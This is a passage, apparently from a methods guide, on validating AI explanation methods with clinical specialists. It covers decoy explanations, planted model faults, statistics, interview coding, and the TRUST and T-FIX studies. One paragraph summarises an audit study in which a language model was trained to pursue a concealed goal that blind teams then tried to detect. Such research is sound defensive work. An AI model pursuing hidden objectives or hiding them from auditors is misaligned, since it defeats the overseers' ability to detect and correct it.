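A study with 20 cases can divide them among the specialists. If 12 specialists each review eight cases, every case receives four or five sets of answers, which is enough to notice a common objection but not to compare cases reliably. Alternatively, each specialist can go through the full sequence for a few cases and a shorter one for the rest, skipping the restatement once he or she has clearly shown an ability to read the chart. Both versions should keep the unaided judgment, because it is too late to ask for it once the specialist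 has seen the explanation. An interviewer can still ask what was wrong with the explanation in a call the next day.

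## Blind review, decoy explanations and planted errors

Even a careful interviewer can run a study that the method being tested cannot fail. If every explanation comes from the developer's method, a specialist who finds them all convincing may be judging them well, or may be willing to approve any explanation shown with a heart-failure chart. To find out which, researchers have to include explanations they know to be false, or use a model they know to be faulty, and not tell the specialist until the end.

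### What to hide

Papers that describe a review as blind can mean quite different things by it.

Some studies hide the method's name so that specialists can't favour the developer's product over a rival. Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues hid it from the two dermatologists in their melanoma study, which makes the ranking of the five methods fairer. But the study included no decoy maps, so it doesn't show whether the dermatologists would have given a meaningless map a lower score.

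Researchers can also hide the model's prediction, so that specialists can't approve an explanation just because they agree with its conclusion. For example, they can show specialists the heat map without the grade and ask what answer it supports. This method doesn't suit SHAP values, which anyone can add up to infer the prediction, or a language model's written reasons, which usually reveal the answer.

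In the retinal study, the ophthalmologists rated how well the highlighted regions fitted the model's diagnosis, so they had to see the diagnosis. Such ratings can miss that a map does not depend on the diagnosis. Maliagkani and colleagues describe the winning method as comparing each patch of the scan with the whole scan and highlighting the patches that differ most. Unlike Grad-CAM, it does not use the predicted disease, so the map would apparently look the same whichever disease the model had named. The team could have shown the ophthalmologists a wrong diagnosis with some of the scans. If the ratings had stayed high, that would have shown that the ophthalmologists were not judging how well the map explained the diagnosis.

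The strictest form of blinding mixes real explanations with decoys and hides from the specialists which are real. The interviewer shouldn't know either. Bangalore participants in the study by Dell and colleagues preferred a phone because the interviewer had called it hers, and an interviewer who knows which chart is real may reveal it with a nod. A colleague can number the files and keep the key until the last session ends.

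### Kinds of decoy

The table uses the invented heart-failure patient again, with a predicted risk of 45% and a chart that shows +15 points for high creatinine, +14 for low sodium and −4 for age.

| Decoy | How to make it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled model | Give the model random parameters, as in the randomisation test, and run the same explanation method | Whether specialists can see any effect of what the model learned |
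| Another patient's explanation | Use the chart of someone with a similar predicted risk | Whether the explanation is specific to this patient |
| Mid-ranked inputs | Present the inputs that the method ranked tenth to twelfth as if they were the top three | Whether the order of importance means anything to specialists |
| Random inputs | Draw three inputs by lot | Whether the method does better than no method |
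| Main factor replaced | Keep the chart but put potassium in place of creatinine | Whether specialists notice an error in the most important item |
| Textbook reasons | Ask a cardiologist who hasn't seen the model's output to list the usual reasons for a high risk | Whether specialists can tell the model's reasons from their profession's |

Decoys made of random inputs are the easiest to reject. A method that can't beat them has a serious problem, but beating them shows little, because any cardiologist will prefer creatinine to an input unrelated to heart failure. Decoys made of mid-ranked inputs are harder to reject, since most of those inputs also matter in heart failure. Failure against them is also harder to interpret, because the method's ranking may be worthless or the top 12 inputs may all have about the same influence on the model.

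Textbook reasons are the hardest decoys to spot because they are fully plausible. They are also the most useful in one respect. Nobody consulted the model in writing them, so the rate at which specialists approve them directly estimates how often specialists approve an explanation that sounds right but has no connection to the model. Earlier examples used an invented figure of 70% for this rate.

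### Making decoys that could win

A decoy is useful only if a specialist could mistake it for a real map. Maps from a scrambled model often look speckled, so a radiologist could reject them by their texture alone. The researchers should give all the maps the same colours, smoothness and resolution. The retinal team rescaled each of its real maps so that the weakest point was 0 and the strongest was 1. Rescaling the decoys too would prevent specialists from identifying them by differences in brightness, but it would also make a map with hardly any signal look as vivid as one with a strong signal.

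Details in a chart can also reveal that it is fake or altered. After researchers alter a SHAP chart, its values must still add up to the predicted risk. A chart borrowed from another patient can't list low sodium if this patient's sodium is normal. The replacement for the main factor should be one that a cardiologist might accept, which is why the table uses potassium.

To check for remaining clues, the researchers can show the pairs to people with no medical training. If these people also pick out the real explanations, the decoys still differ in some way that can be noticed without medical knowledge. The real explanation should appear on the left or right at random, because people may prefer one side even when the options are identical, as shoppers did when choosing among stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's study.

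A decoy also has to be false. Yona and Greenfeld found that a scrambled model may respond to the same object as the trained one. Similarly, potassium may turn out to have a large effect on the predicted risk. Before using the potassium chart, the researchers should change the patient's potassium, run the model again, and check that the prediction hardly changes.

### How many correct choices are enough

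Suppose a specialist sees 20 pairs, each with one real explanation and one decoy, and picks the real one 15 times. A person who guessed would be right half the time on average, and the chance of getting 15 or more right by guessing is:

(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) ÷ 2²⁰ = 21,700 ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 2.1%

The numbers in the brackets count the ways to get exactly 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 right, and 2²⁰ is the number of possible sequences of answers. By the usual 5% standard, 15 out of 20 passes but 14 does not, because guessing would get 14 or more right 5.8% of the time. Eight out of ten is a higher proportion than 15 out of 20, but it also fails, because guessing would get eight or more right about 5.5% of the time.

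Specialists who can tell real explanations from decoys can also fail a short test, so a failure doesn't show that they lack the ability. A specialist who recognises the real explanation 70% of the time has only a 42% chance of getting at least 15 of 20 pairs right. Giving her about an 80% chance of passing would take 40 pairs and a pass mark of 26.

When 12 specialists judge the same 20 pairs, their 240 answers are not 240 independent trials. Suppose the specialists all learned from the same textbook and make identical choices, which are right on 13 of the pairs. That gives 156 correct answers out of 240, or 65%. If the answers were independent, guessing would do this well about twice in a million studies. But because the specialists all agree, the study contains only 20 separate choices, and guessing would get 13 or more of 20 right 13% of the time. The result is therefore little evidence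 that the specialists were doing more than guessing.

Real specialists agree less than this, and the truth lies somewhere in between. To account for their agreement, the researchers can keep everyone's answers unchanged, swap the labels "real" and "decoy" at random within each pair, and recount the correct answers. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often random labels produce at least as many correct answers as the true ones. Each swap applies to all 12 specialists at once, so the calculation takes their agreement into account. The researchers could also give each specialist different pairs, but they would then need to make many more decoys.

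Researchers shouldn't single out the best performer either. If all 12 specialists guessed independently, there would be a 22% chance that at least one scored 15 or more out of 20.

A specialist who sees explanations in pairs knows that exactly one is real, which never happens at work. The study can instead show explanations one at a time and ask her to approve or reject each. Suppose she approves eight of ten real explanations. Without decoys, the reported result would be 80% approval. If she also approves six of ten decoys, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or 1.33, and her approval raises the probability that an explanation is faithful from 50% to only 57%. If she approves two decoys, the ratio is 4 and the probability rises to 80%. Both estimates are rough with so few cases, and they hold only if unfaithful explanations are about as convincing as the decoys.

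### Why passing does not prove faithfulness

Specialists can't see inside the model, so when they pick the real explanations, it is usually because those explanations make more medical sense. If the model has learned something sensible about heart failure, its real explanations will tend to be more sensible than random ones, and a cardiologist will prefer them for that reason.

An unfaithful method could pass in the same way. For example, a program could ignore the model and outline the tumour in every scan. Neurosurgeons would almost always pick its maps over maps from a scrambled model. The program would do badly only against the textbook decoys, because they would look much the same as its maps.

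A faithful method can also fail the test. If the pneumonia model responds to the hospital's label, radiologists would prefer a decoy that marks the lung to an explanation that correctly marks the label.

It helps to give specialists some evidence about the model before they choose. The researchers might show that the predicted risk stays at 45% when the sodium is changed to a normal value but falls to 25% when the creatinine is changed to a normal value, and then ask which of two charts fits these results. The question is then about the model, although a statistician could answer it as well as a cardiologist.

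### Gene interactions in the heart

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and other institutions used blind review with decoys in a genetics project, then tested some of the gene interactions their method suggested in a laboratory. *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2023 preprint; final version in *Nature Cardiovascular Research*, 2025) looked for epistasis, in which the effect of one gene depends on another, that contributes to thickening of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber.

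The team used a neural network to estimate the mass of the left ventricle from the MRI scans of 29,661 people. Two standard genetic analyses cut the list of genetic variants from about 15 million to 1,405. The team then trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees whose predictions are combined, to distinguish people with a high heart mass from people with a low one. The explanation method, lo-siRF, searched for variants that often appeared together on the same path through a tree and grouped them by gene. It kept only the interactions that held up under three different definitions of "high" and "low". Three interactions remained, pairing the gene CCDC141 with the genes IGF1R and TTN and with a stretch of DNA near the gene TNKS.

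The forest was a weak predictor, with about 55% accuracy where guessing would give 50%. The team had first tried to predict the diagnosis of an inherited heart-muscle disease, but gave up when no model did better than chance. That was sensible, because explaining a model that had learned nothing would have wasted the biologists' time.

Sanchez and Yu (2026) describe the review in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*. Cardiovascular biologists reviewed the suggested genes and interactions blind, with mid-ranked and random interactions mixed in as negative controls (cases in which a sound test should find nothing). Sanchez and Yu don't report how many biologists took part, or how many decoys they saw or approved. The preprint's main text and methods describe the computing and laboratory work at length but not the review. The design is a good model for others to copy, but these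 accounts don't show whether the biologists could tell the method's suggestions from random ones.

The source of the random interactions would also matter. Earlier studies had already linked both TTN and CCDC141 to left ventricular mass. A cardiovascular biologist would probably recognise TTN at once, and could reject a gene with no known role in the heart just as quickly. So random pairs drawn from the 1,405 preselected variants would be much better decoys than pairs from the whole genome.

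For the laboratory tests, the researchers grew heart-muscle cells from the stem cells of a patient with the inherited disease and from healthy cells. They silenced three genes one at a time and two pairs of genes together, then measured how much the cells shrank. The table gives the reduction in median size for the interaction that lo-siRF ranked highest.

| Silenced | Diseased cells | Healthy cells |
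|---|---|---|
| CCDC141 | 3.2% | No effect |
| IGF1R | 5.3% | 6.6% |
| Both | 8.5% | 9.3% |

In healthy cells, silencing both genes reduced median cell size by 9.3%, more than the 6.6% the separate effects would predict, which suggests an interaction. In diseased cells, the separate effects of 3.2% and 5.3% add up to exactly the combined effect of 8.5%, so the medians alone show no interaction. Wang and colleagues did find an interaction in diseased cells using regression (p < 0.0001), and the largest cells shrank more than typical ones. But the regression pooled thousands of cells from only a few batches. Cells from the same batch resemble each other, much like verdicts from the same specialist, so the very small p-value is weaker evidence than it looks.

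Sanchez and Yu report that laboratory experiments confirmed four of five suggested genes and interactions, but they don't say which one failed. The five are presumably the three genes and two pairs. With only five tests, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 38% to 96%.

The laboratory stage also had no decoys. The researchers compared the silenced cells with cells given an inactive treatment, but they did not silence any mid-ranked or random pairs, so nobody knows how often an arbitrary pair of heart genes would have been "confirmed". If half of arbitrary pairs would be confirmed, at least four of five such pairs would succeed by chance in 19% of studies. If only a tenth would be, this would happen in about one study in 2,000.

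The four successes can't be credited to the method alone either. According to *Statistical Machine Learning for Reliable Hypothesis Generation in Biomedical Problems* (Tang, 2023), the researchers chose what to test by combining lo-siRF's recommendations with prior expert knowledge. IGF1R is the most persuasive candidate because none of its variants had reached significance in the standard genetic analyses, so the method added something to those analyses.

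Stanford Medicine (2026) says the study established epistasis as a key driver of cardiac hypertrophy. The preprint's claims are more cautious. The study covers people of a single ancestry, and the team could not repeat the genetic analysis in another population because no comparable data existed. The laboratory results are evidence that lo-siRF is useful for choosing experiments, but they provide little evidence of its faithfulness because they are about heart cells rather than the model. A better argument for faithfulness is that the method takes its interactions directly from the paths in the forest.

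### What the TRUST framework requires

Sanchez and Yu describe the heart study in their proposal for TRUST, a five-tier framework for grading explanation methods. Each successive tier requires stronger evidence from outside the developer's own tests. A method should faithfully describe an accurate model for a relevant purpose (tier 1), withstand expert review (tier 2), give stable results that different professions understand the same way (tier 3), work on many data sets (tier 4), and lead to predictions that new experiments confirm (tier 5).

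The framework requires expert reviewers to be independent and established. The procedure has to counter confirmation bias, and Sanchez and Yu recommend doing this with blinding and negative controls. Explanations should come in a form experts already use, such as an equation or a standard scoring sheet, so that they spend their effort on the reasoning. Because experts can't read everything, researchers should choose cases deliberately, for instance near the model's decision threshold or in high-risk groups. They can also group explanations that follow the same logic and have experts review each group.

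Requiring explanations in a form familiar to specialists makes them easier to check, but also easier to approve without checking. Sanchez and Yu acknowledge part of this problem when they warn that familiarity must not shut out new kinds of insight. They set no pass mark and no minimum number of experts or decoys, so a developer could meet the requirement with two biologists and three decoys.

They graded four methods:

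| Tier | iRF, the family that includes lo-siRF | CD-T | SPEX | GCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: foundations | Fully met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| 2: expert review | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| 3: shared understanding | Fully met | Partly met | Not met | Partly met |
| 4: range | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| 5: new experiments | Fully met | Not met | Not met | Fully met |

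None of them fully meets the standard for expert review. iRF comes closest, and Sanchez and Yu's main reservation is that it can produce more candidates than biologists have time to review. An earlier study of fruit flies checked its results against the literature, and published experiments supported 16 of 20 interactions.

CD-T traces the components of a language model that lead to an answer. Urologists reviewed the words it highlighted for a model that grades prostate cancer from pathology reports, and found diagnostically relevant criteria among them. But CD-T also describes the model's internal computation, and it is unclear whether urologists can connect that description with clinical reasons. SPEX finds combinations of words that jointly affect a language model's answer. Its developers compared these combinations with passages that people had marked as relevant, but no expert reviewed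 the combinations interactively.

GCT produces short descriptions of what activates a region of the brain, such as "body parts". It rediscovered several regions already known to neuroscientists, but without a blind review. Its strength is that it then tests the descriptions. A language model writes a story designed to activate the region, and researchers scan people's brains to see whether it does. Some of these tests failed, and success rates were generally below the 80% that Sanchez and Yu give for iRF.

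Yu helped develop all four methods, and iRF inspired the framework in which it scores best, so the grades are better treated as a worked example than as an independent ranking. The low grades are more credible than the high ones because she had no obvious motive to find fault with her own work.

### Planted errors

A decoy is a false explanation of an honest model. In a planted-error study, the researchers leave the explanation method alone and damage the model, so that they know something true about it that a good explanation ought to reveal. The steps for a chest X-ray model might be:

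1. Add a small mark to most of the training images that show pneumonia, and to few of the others.
2. Train one model on these images and another on clean ones.
3. Confirm that the first model uses the mark, by adding it to healthy X-rays and seeing whether the predictions change.
4. Show radiologists explanations from both models without saying which is which, and ask what each model relies on and whether they would use it.
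5. Ask a second group the same questions without explanations.

The third step is essential because a model may learn to recognize the disease instead of relying on the mark, in which case radiologists who report no fault are right.

Unlike decoys, this design exposes specialists who simply prefer plausible maps, because the faithful explanation of the damaged model is the odd-looking one. It also gives a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. Suppose nine of 12 radiologists report a fault in the damaged model and five of 12 report one in the clean model. The detection rate is 75%, but the false-alarm rate is 42%, so a hospital that acted on their reports would reject many sound models. If eight of 12 find the fault without explanations, the explanations have contributed very little.

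In the standard early example, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained image models on data with planted false cues and then tested three kinds of explanation: maps of important pixels, scores for human-named concepts, and lists of influential training images. The explanations were poor at exposing a cue that the user didn't already suspect, especially a diffuse one such as a blurred background. Pixel maps also sometimes highlighted a false cue that the model did not rely on. Researchers should not hint at what they have planted, because a specialist who knows that the fault may be a hospital label will look for one in the corner of the X-ray.

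Later researchers planted faults in language models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams, who didn't know the goal, to find out what was wrong. Three teams succeeded. The fourth could only converse with the model, without access to its internals or training data. The result shows that investigators can find a planted fault, but because the teams combined several techniques, it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) instead used deliberately biased models to measure the effect on doctors' diagnoses.

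Researchers can apply the same idea without specialists by building a known answer into the data. The developers of lo-siRF simulated genetic data in which genes had only separate effects, so any interaction the method reported would be a false alarm. They also simulated data with interactions. Sanchez and Yu report that lo-siRF kept false alarms under control in the first case and found more of the true interactions than linear models did in the second. This kind of test takes little effort, so it makes sense to run it before asking biologists for their time.

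Planted faults tend to be cruder than natural ones. A mark in the corner is easy to see once the heat map highlights it, whereas a model that relies on a subtle difference between scanners may produce a map that looks normal. Developers who have several versions of a model can instead ask specialists to judge from the explanations which versions are better. CD-T's explanations reportedly helped the urologists do this. But nobody knows exactly why the worse model is worse, so specialists may choose correctly for reasons that have little to do with its fault.

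### Consent, deception and cost

Researchers can hide which explanations are false without deceiving anyone. The consent form can state that some explanations are deliberately wrong, that the interviewer doesn't know which, and that participants will be told afterwards. Specialists who read this will be more suspicious than usual and will probably reject more real explanations too. Approval rates will then be lower than in practice, but the comparison between real explanations and decoys will still be fair.

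To measure how readily specialists approve explanations when they suspect nothing, the researchers would have to leave out the warning. That is deception, even if nobody lies, and an ethics committee should decide whether the result justifies it. For most validation studies it probably doesn't, since the comparison with decoys provides the main result. Planted errors raise the same issue, but telling specialists that "one or more of these models may have a serious fault" is usually enough to keep the study honest without revealing where the fault is.

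Researchers should debrief participants afterwards and give each of them a list of the false explanations and what was wrong with them. A resident who has spent an hour with charts of false explanations may remember one of them on the ward. The cases should be old ones, unconnected to any patient whose treatment is still undecided. Participants also need to know who will see their scores, because in a study of 12 cardiologists from one hospital, colleagues could easily work out who failed to spot the decoys.

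The main constraint is the specialists' time. At six minutes a case, the full interview sequence would take two hours for 20 pairs. Asking only for a choice between two explanations might take a minute and a half per pair, or 30 minutes in total, which leaves time to cover a few cases in depth. When specialists judge explanations one at a time, it is worth spending half the session on decoys. If the approval rates for real explanations and decoys vary by similar amounts, 15 real explanations and five decoys give a comparison only about as precise as 15 items split evenly.

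A programmer can make a decoy in an afternoon by scrambling a model or swapping two patients' charts, though making it look like a real explanation takes longer. Planted errors take more work because someone has to prepare the data, train at least one extra model and verify the fault. This may take a few days for a small image classifier. A hospital that has bought a commercial model usually can't retrain it, so it has to rely on decoys or on faults it already knows about.

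## Analysing the answers and reporting them

Haas and colleagues recorded interviews with 15 participants (twelve cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist), each lasting between 27 and 43 minutes. A prototype model had estimated one patient's risk of sudden deterioration from seven laboratory values, and every participant saw that estimate explained with SHAP values, a set of counterfactuals and a rule. The paper reports the interviews in a table of counts and about thirty short quotations. To judge the study, readers need to know how the researchers derived the counts from the recordings and what conclusions the counts can support.

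### From remarks to categories

Researchers usually analyse interviews by coding them. They read the transcript, mark each passage relevant to the study's question, and give it one or more labels, called codes. They fix some codes in advance and add others as they read. Haas and colleagues took seven fixed categories from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, including comprehension, completeness and trust, and recorded each remark as positive or negative. They then added categories for topics outside the scale, such as whether an explanation matched the participant's own reasoning and whether the participant had misunderstood it.

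Fixed categories make comparisons between explanations fair, because the interviewer asks everyone about each category, but they cover only what the researchers foresaw. In the cardiology interviews, the misreadings went into an added category, so an analysis limited to the scale could have missed them. The interviewer has not asked everyone about an added category, however, so its count includes only the people who happened to raise the topic.

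A single sentence may need several codes. Suppose a cardiologist says, "Sodium is what I would have picked, though I'm not sure what the 14 means." A coder who records this only as approval misses the more useful information, which is that the cardiologist is unsure what the 14 means.

Once a pattern appears, the researchers should look for cases that contradict it. If the draft finding is that cardiologists trust the bar chart because it matches their experience, the researchers should search every transcript for someone who said the chart matched their experience but still distrusted it. They can then revise the finding or report the exceptions beside it. Haas and colleagues mention that two participants ranked the rule first, against the general trend, and take this as a sign that opinions vary within a field. In a fuller search, they would also examine what set those two apart, such as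 their experience with AI or how they intended to use the explanation.

Counts of remarks and counts of people are easy to confuse. Haas and colleagues sensibly report both, because one talkative participant can make half the remarks on a topic. But they write that eleven respondents found the rule incomplete, while their table lists eleven remarks from ten people.

### Double coding and Krippendorff's alpha

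Because coding involves judgment, a second researcher should code part of the material independently. *Coding linguistic elements in clinical interactions* (2022), a step-by-step guide, recommends using a random subset of at least 10% and checking separately whether the coders pick out the same passages and whether they put them in the same categories. Low agreement in the first test is useful because it exposes vague definitions. The three coders in *Implementation and Sustainability of Hospital-based Addiction Consultation Services* (2025) agreed less than they wanted, so they went through the discrepancies, clarified the codes and repeated the test.

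The percentage of passages on which coders agree can be misleading, since most codes apply to very few passages. Suppose two coders search 100 passages for remarks that an explanation is wrong. Both mark the same two passages, and each marks one more that the other does not. They agree on 98 of the 100 passages, but on only two of the four that either marked.

Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for chance, works for coders as well as for specialists. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, describes it as applicable wherever several observers produce data from the same material. For the two coders, the calculation is:

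observed disagreement = 2 ÷ 100 = 0.020

disagreement expected by chance = (2 × 6 × 194) ÷ (200 × 199) ≈ 0.058

alpha = 1 − (0.020 ÷ 0.058) ≈ 0.66

The coders made 200 decisions between them, of which 6 were "marked" and 194 "not marked". The second line is the probability that two decisions drawn at random from the 200 would differ. Although the coders agreed 98% of the time, the result is just below 0.667, the minimum for tentative conclusions.

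The same thing happens in real studies. In *Anticipated barriers and enablers to signing up for a weight management program* (2023), two coders agreed 99.49% of the time at one stage of the analysis and 83.33% at another. Cohen's kappa, an agreement measure that corrects for chance, was almost the same at both stages (0.65 and 0.66).

The usual thresholds of 0.667 and 0.8 are only conventions. *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of the manual for the qualitative analysis software ATLAS.ti, advises stricter ones if the results could put someone's life at risk.

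In the cardiology study, two researchers independently coded eight of the 15 interviews and reached an alpha of 0.815. They then discussed their differences, settled the codebook and divided the other seven interviews between them. The figure measures their agreement before the codebook was final, and nobody measured agreement on the remaining interviews. It would probably have been higher there, because the researchers had talked through their differences. The figure also covers all the codes together, so good agreement on common codes could hide poor agreement on rare ones. One of the two interviewers had helped to develop the prototype, and the same pair seem to have done the coding. If both tended to hear a polite "interesting" as praise, alpha would still be high.

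Even an alpha of 1 can't show whether the participants were right, because alpha measures only how consistently the coders classified their answers. The interviewers asked what each explanation revealed about the reliability or accuracy of the prediction, and nine of the 15 participants answered positively about the SHAP chart. But SHAP values add up to the model's output whether or not the prediction is correct. The chart could help someone judge reliability only indirectly, for instance by exposing an absurd reason for the prediction.

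### What the cardiology interviews support

The clearest result is the ranking. The paper gives the average ranks and some of the counts, from which one can work out the rest:

| | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Counterfactual explanations | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Rule | 2 | 3 | 10 |

If the participants had no preference, each would have a one-in-three chance of putting SHAP first. The probability of 12 or more first places out of 15 would then be:

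(3,640 + 420 + 30 + 1) ÷ 3¹⁵ = 4,091 ÷ 14,348,907 ≈ 0.03%

The numbers in the brackets are the numbers of ways to get exactly 12, 13, 14 and 15 first places. The result is about 3 in 10,000, or 9 in 10,000 after allowing for the possibility that any of the three methods could have been the favourite. So the preference is real, at least among people like these, whom the team found through professional networks and referrals.

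It is less clear whether participants preferred the SHAP values or the chart that displayed them. The SHAP values came as a coloured bar chart, the counterfactuals as a table of figures, and the rule as a few lines of text. Ten participants praised the chart's layout, and one said that in everyday practice "visualization beats text". Haas and colleagues chose different formats to cover a range of styles, so a preference for bar charts would produce the same ranking as a preference for SHAP values. A study could separate the two by drawing the counterfactuals as bars.

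The ranking does not measure faithfulness. One cardiologist approved of the SHAP chart because it put NT-proBNP first, as the cardiologist would have guessed. NT-proBNP is a substance in the blood that rises when the heart is under strain, and doctors routinely use it to assess heart failure. The cardiologist would probably have approved of a chart from a completely different model if it also put NT-proBNP first.

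The participants were also unlikely to see an implausible explanation. Before the interviews, two cardiologists with 42 and 44 years of experience had reviewed the patient's case and all three explanations for clinical plausibility. Both were involved in the project, though neither had helped to develop the model. One headed the heart-failure section at the hospital that supplied the data. It was reasonable to check the material before taking up clinicians' time. But other cardiologists were likely to find the same explanations plausible, so the participants' agreement partly repeats the earlier check.

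All 15 participants saw the same single example of each method. Interviewing more people would have given a better estimate of how cardiologists react to that chart, but no information about how they would react to another. The finding on saturation is also limited to that example. Haas and colleagues found no substantively new codes after the 13th interview, so the last two added none. If one specialist in five held an objection that had not yet come up, there would be a 64% chance that neither of the last two would raise it. More interviews with the same example also couldn't reveal an objection that only a different patient would provoke.

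One of the added codes, "agreement", covers remarks that an explanation matched the participant's own reasoning. Ten people said this about the SHAP chart, eight about the counterfactuals and four about the rule. The table has a dash in place of the number who disagreed. The other five participants may have disagreed with the SHAP chart or not mentioned the subject, which was not among the standard questions. The result could therefore be 67% agreement or 100% of those who expressed a view. It would have been better to report how many said the explanation matched their reasoning, how many said it conflicted, and how many did not say.

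The criticisms are more informative than the praise. Six of the 15 people misread the table of counterfactuals, taking its three alternative scenarios for successive measurements of the same patient, even though the interviewers had introduced each explanation beforehand. On a ward, someone who made this mistake might think that the patient was already recovering. The misreading rate was 40%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 20% to 64%, and even 20% would be a good reason to redesign the table.

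The favourite method, SHAP, also caused confusion. Seven of the 15 people were unsure about some aspect of its chart, such as what a SHAP value is. Yet 14 said that the chart improved their understanding of the prediction, so at least six people said this despite having been confused at some point. A brief explanation cleared up the confusion in the interviews, but a doctor using the system at work would have nobody to ask.

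Ten participants complained that the rule was too simple or told them little they didn't know. "I already knew that," said the internist. But eleven participants called the rule useful, so at least six said both. Some thought it would suit non-specialists or a letter to a general practitioner. Participants valued familiarity in the bar chart when it gave the reason they expected, but many saw no point in the rule when it named two familiar laboratory values.

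Haas and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They say one example per method is too few and recommend including borderline cases. They note that their recruitment may have favoured people interested in digital health, although eight of the 15 participants had never used AI at work, and that the order of the explanations may have had some effect. They also say the model, which they built from only 173 observations, is not fit for clinical use. For later studies, they suggest measuring the accuracy of decisions and the ability to detect the model's errors. The interviews do support their main conclusions, which concern what clinicians prefer and find difficult.

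### Five clinicians' ratings

*Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi, 2026) reports a much smaller evaluation. Its model classifies whether patients who have had weight-loss surgery are in remission from diabetes. Five clinicians from one institution rated their agreement with seven statements about the model's SHAP explanations, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the average ratings ranged from 3.60 to 4.60.

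Algeffari and colleagues caution that a panel of this size at a single site can only suggest hypotheses, and that its ratings reflect hypothetical willingness to use the tool rather than clinical benefit. Many papers leave out these caveats, though they take only a couple of sentences. The cardiology interviews give more detail about what people misunderstood, but in this study, too, two clinicians said that one of the charts needed further explanation. An endocrinologist warned that doctors might mistake a SHAP value for the size of a clinical effect.

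The clinicians gave their highest rating, 4.60, to the explanations' consistency with established clinical knowledge, and their lowest, 3.60, to how easy the main SHAP chart was to understand without technical training.

The explanations made medical sense because some of the model's inputs overlapped with the definition of remission. The study defines remission as an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) below 6.5% at least three months after the patient has stopped all diabetes drugs, and the inputs included the patient's current HbA1c and use of diabetes tablets. Algeffari and colleagues acknowledge that the importance of some inputs may be "quasi-tautological". To test how much the model depended on such inputs, they removed those closely tied to the outcome. The model's AUC (the probability that it ranks a random patient in remission above a random patient who is not) fell from 0.889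 to 0.760.

Clinicians know that blood sugar is related to remission from diabetes, so the overlap made the explanations *more* plausible, and the problem could not be seen from the rating of 4.60. The paper's discussion of one patient's chart shows a similar problem. An HbA1c of 5.5% had lowered this patient's estimated chance of remission, which the paper attributes to "persisting hyperglycemia", meaning high blood sugar. But 5.5% is well below the study's own limit of 6.5%. This was a reason to question the model, but the paper instead offered a medical explanation that did not fit the number.

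### Turning specialists' standards into an automatic score

Researchers can't interview specialists about every explanation when a language model produces thousands. In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) tried to collect specialists' standards once and have another language model apply them. They compared six language models with four prompt styles on seven tasks, such as predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and classifying exploding stars. With 100 examples per task, that makes 16,800 explanations.

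The procedure works as follows:

1. A language model searches the literature and drafts a list of criteria for the task. One criterion for sepsis is that age over 65 increases the risk. Specialists then delete, add and refine criteria.
2. A second language model splits each explanation into separate claims.
3. It discards claims that the input data do not support or that do not help to explain the prediction.
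4. It groups the remaining claims by criterion and rates each group as complete (1), partial (0.5) or no alignment (0).
5. Each claim receives the highest rating of any group it belongs to. Claims that the model discarded or could not match to a criterion receive 0. The score is the average over all claims.

The grouping came from the specialists. An early version scored each claim separately, and they objected that some medical criteria require several findings at once. For example, one standard test for sepsis needs at least two abnormal signs, so a fever alone can't satisfy it.

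Havaldar and colleagues checked the procedure in two ways. First, six annotators examined 35 explanations containing 295 claims, with two annotators for each explanation. They judged the final ratings to be 92% accurate, but the kappa between annotators was only 0.41. The annotators were doctoral students and co-authors, whom the specialists had trained. Second, the specialists reviewed 10 to 20 examples per task and largely agreed with the ratings, although the medical prompts needed more revision first. They found some odd errors, such as a heart category that treated 30 as an advanced age. Both checks tested whether the language model applied the criteria as a specialist would, not whether the explanations were faithful.

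An invented example shows how confirmation can affect the score. Suppose a sepsis model relies partly on the ward a patient came from, because one ward in the training data had unusually sick patients. Its explanation contains three claims: the patient has a fever, the heart rate is high, and the patient came from ward 4. The first two together satisfy a criterion, and the third matches none. The score is (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3, or 0.67. If the explanation omits the ward, the score rises to 1.

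The more faithful explanation therefore gets the lower score. A developer who chooses or trains models by this score will favour models whose explanations leave out anything a specialist would not expect. In an interview, a physician might have asked why ward 4 was relevant.

The specialists left about 90% of the draft criteria unchanged. The draft may have been good, but it may also have anchored their judgement, because they had not written down their own criteria first. The instructions for extending the method to a new field make review by a specialist optional, so a developer could report a score for "expert alignment" that no expert had influenced.

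A high score doesn't indicate that the answer is right either. Havaldar and colleagues found no consistent correlation between the score and accuracy, and concluded that the two measure different things. When they asked GPT-5-mini to classify astronomical objects into 14 types and explain its answers, the explanations scored 0.89 on average, but only 19% of the answers were correct. Many of the explanations must have been misleading, giving expert-sounding reasons for a wrong answer.

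Havaldar and colleagues describe expert alignment as separate from faithfulness, and the score could be quite useful as an easy way to measure plausibility. It can flag explanations that include made-up findings or leave out standard evidence. The researchers also say that a low score may mean that a model relies on irrelevant features, in which case the developer should investigate the model before trying to improve the score.

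### When stated standards don't match judgments

Lists of criteria also depend on specialists being able to put their standards into words. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption with nine experts who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. The experts later described their professional background, their criteria for each quality and their reasoning on a few examples. The researchers then edited selected parts of a small language model to imitate each expert, and counted how often it gave exactly the same score as the expert.

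| Information about the expert | Average exact matches | Compared with background alone |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 29% | |
| Background and criteria | 26% | Better for 1 expert, worse for 7, unchanged for 1 |
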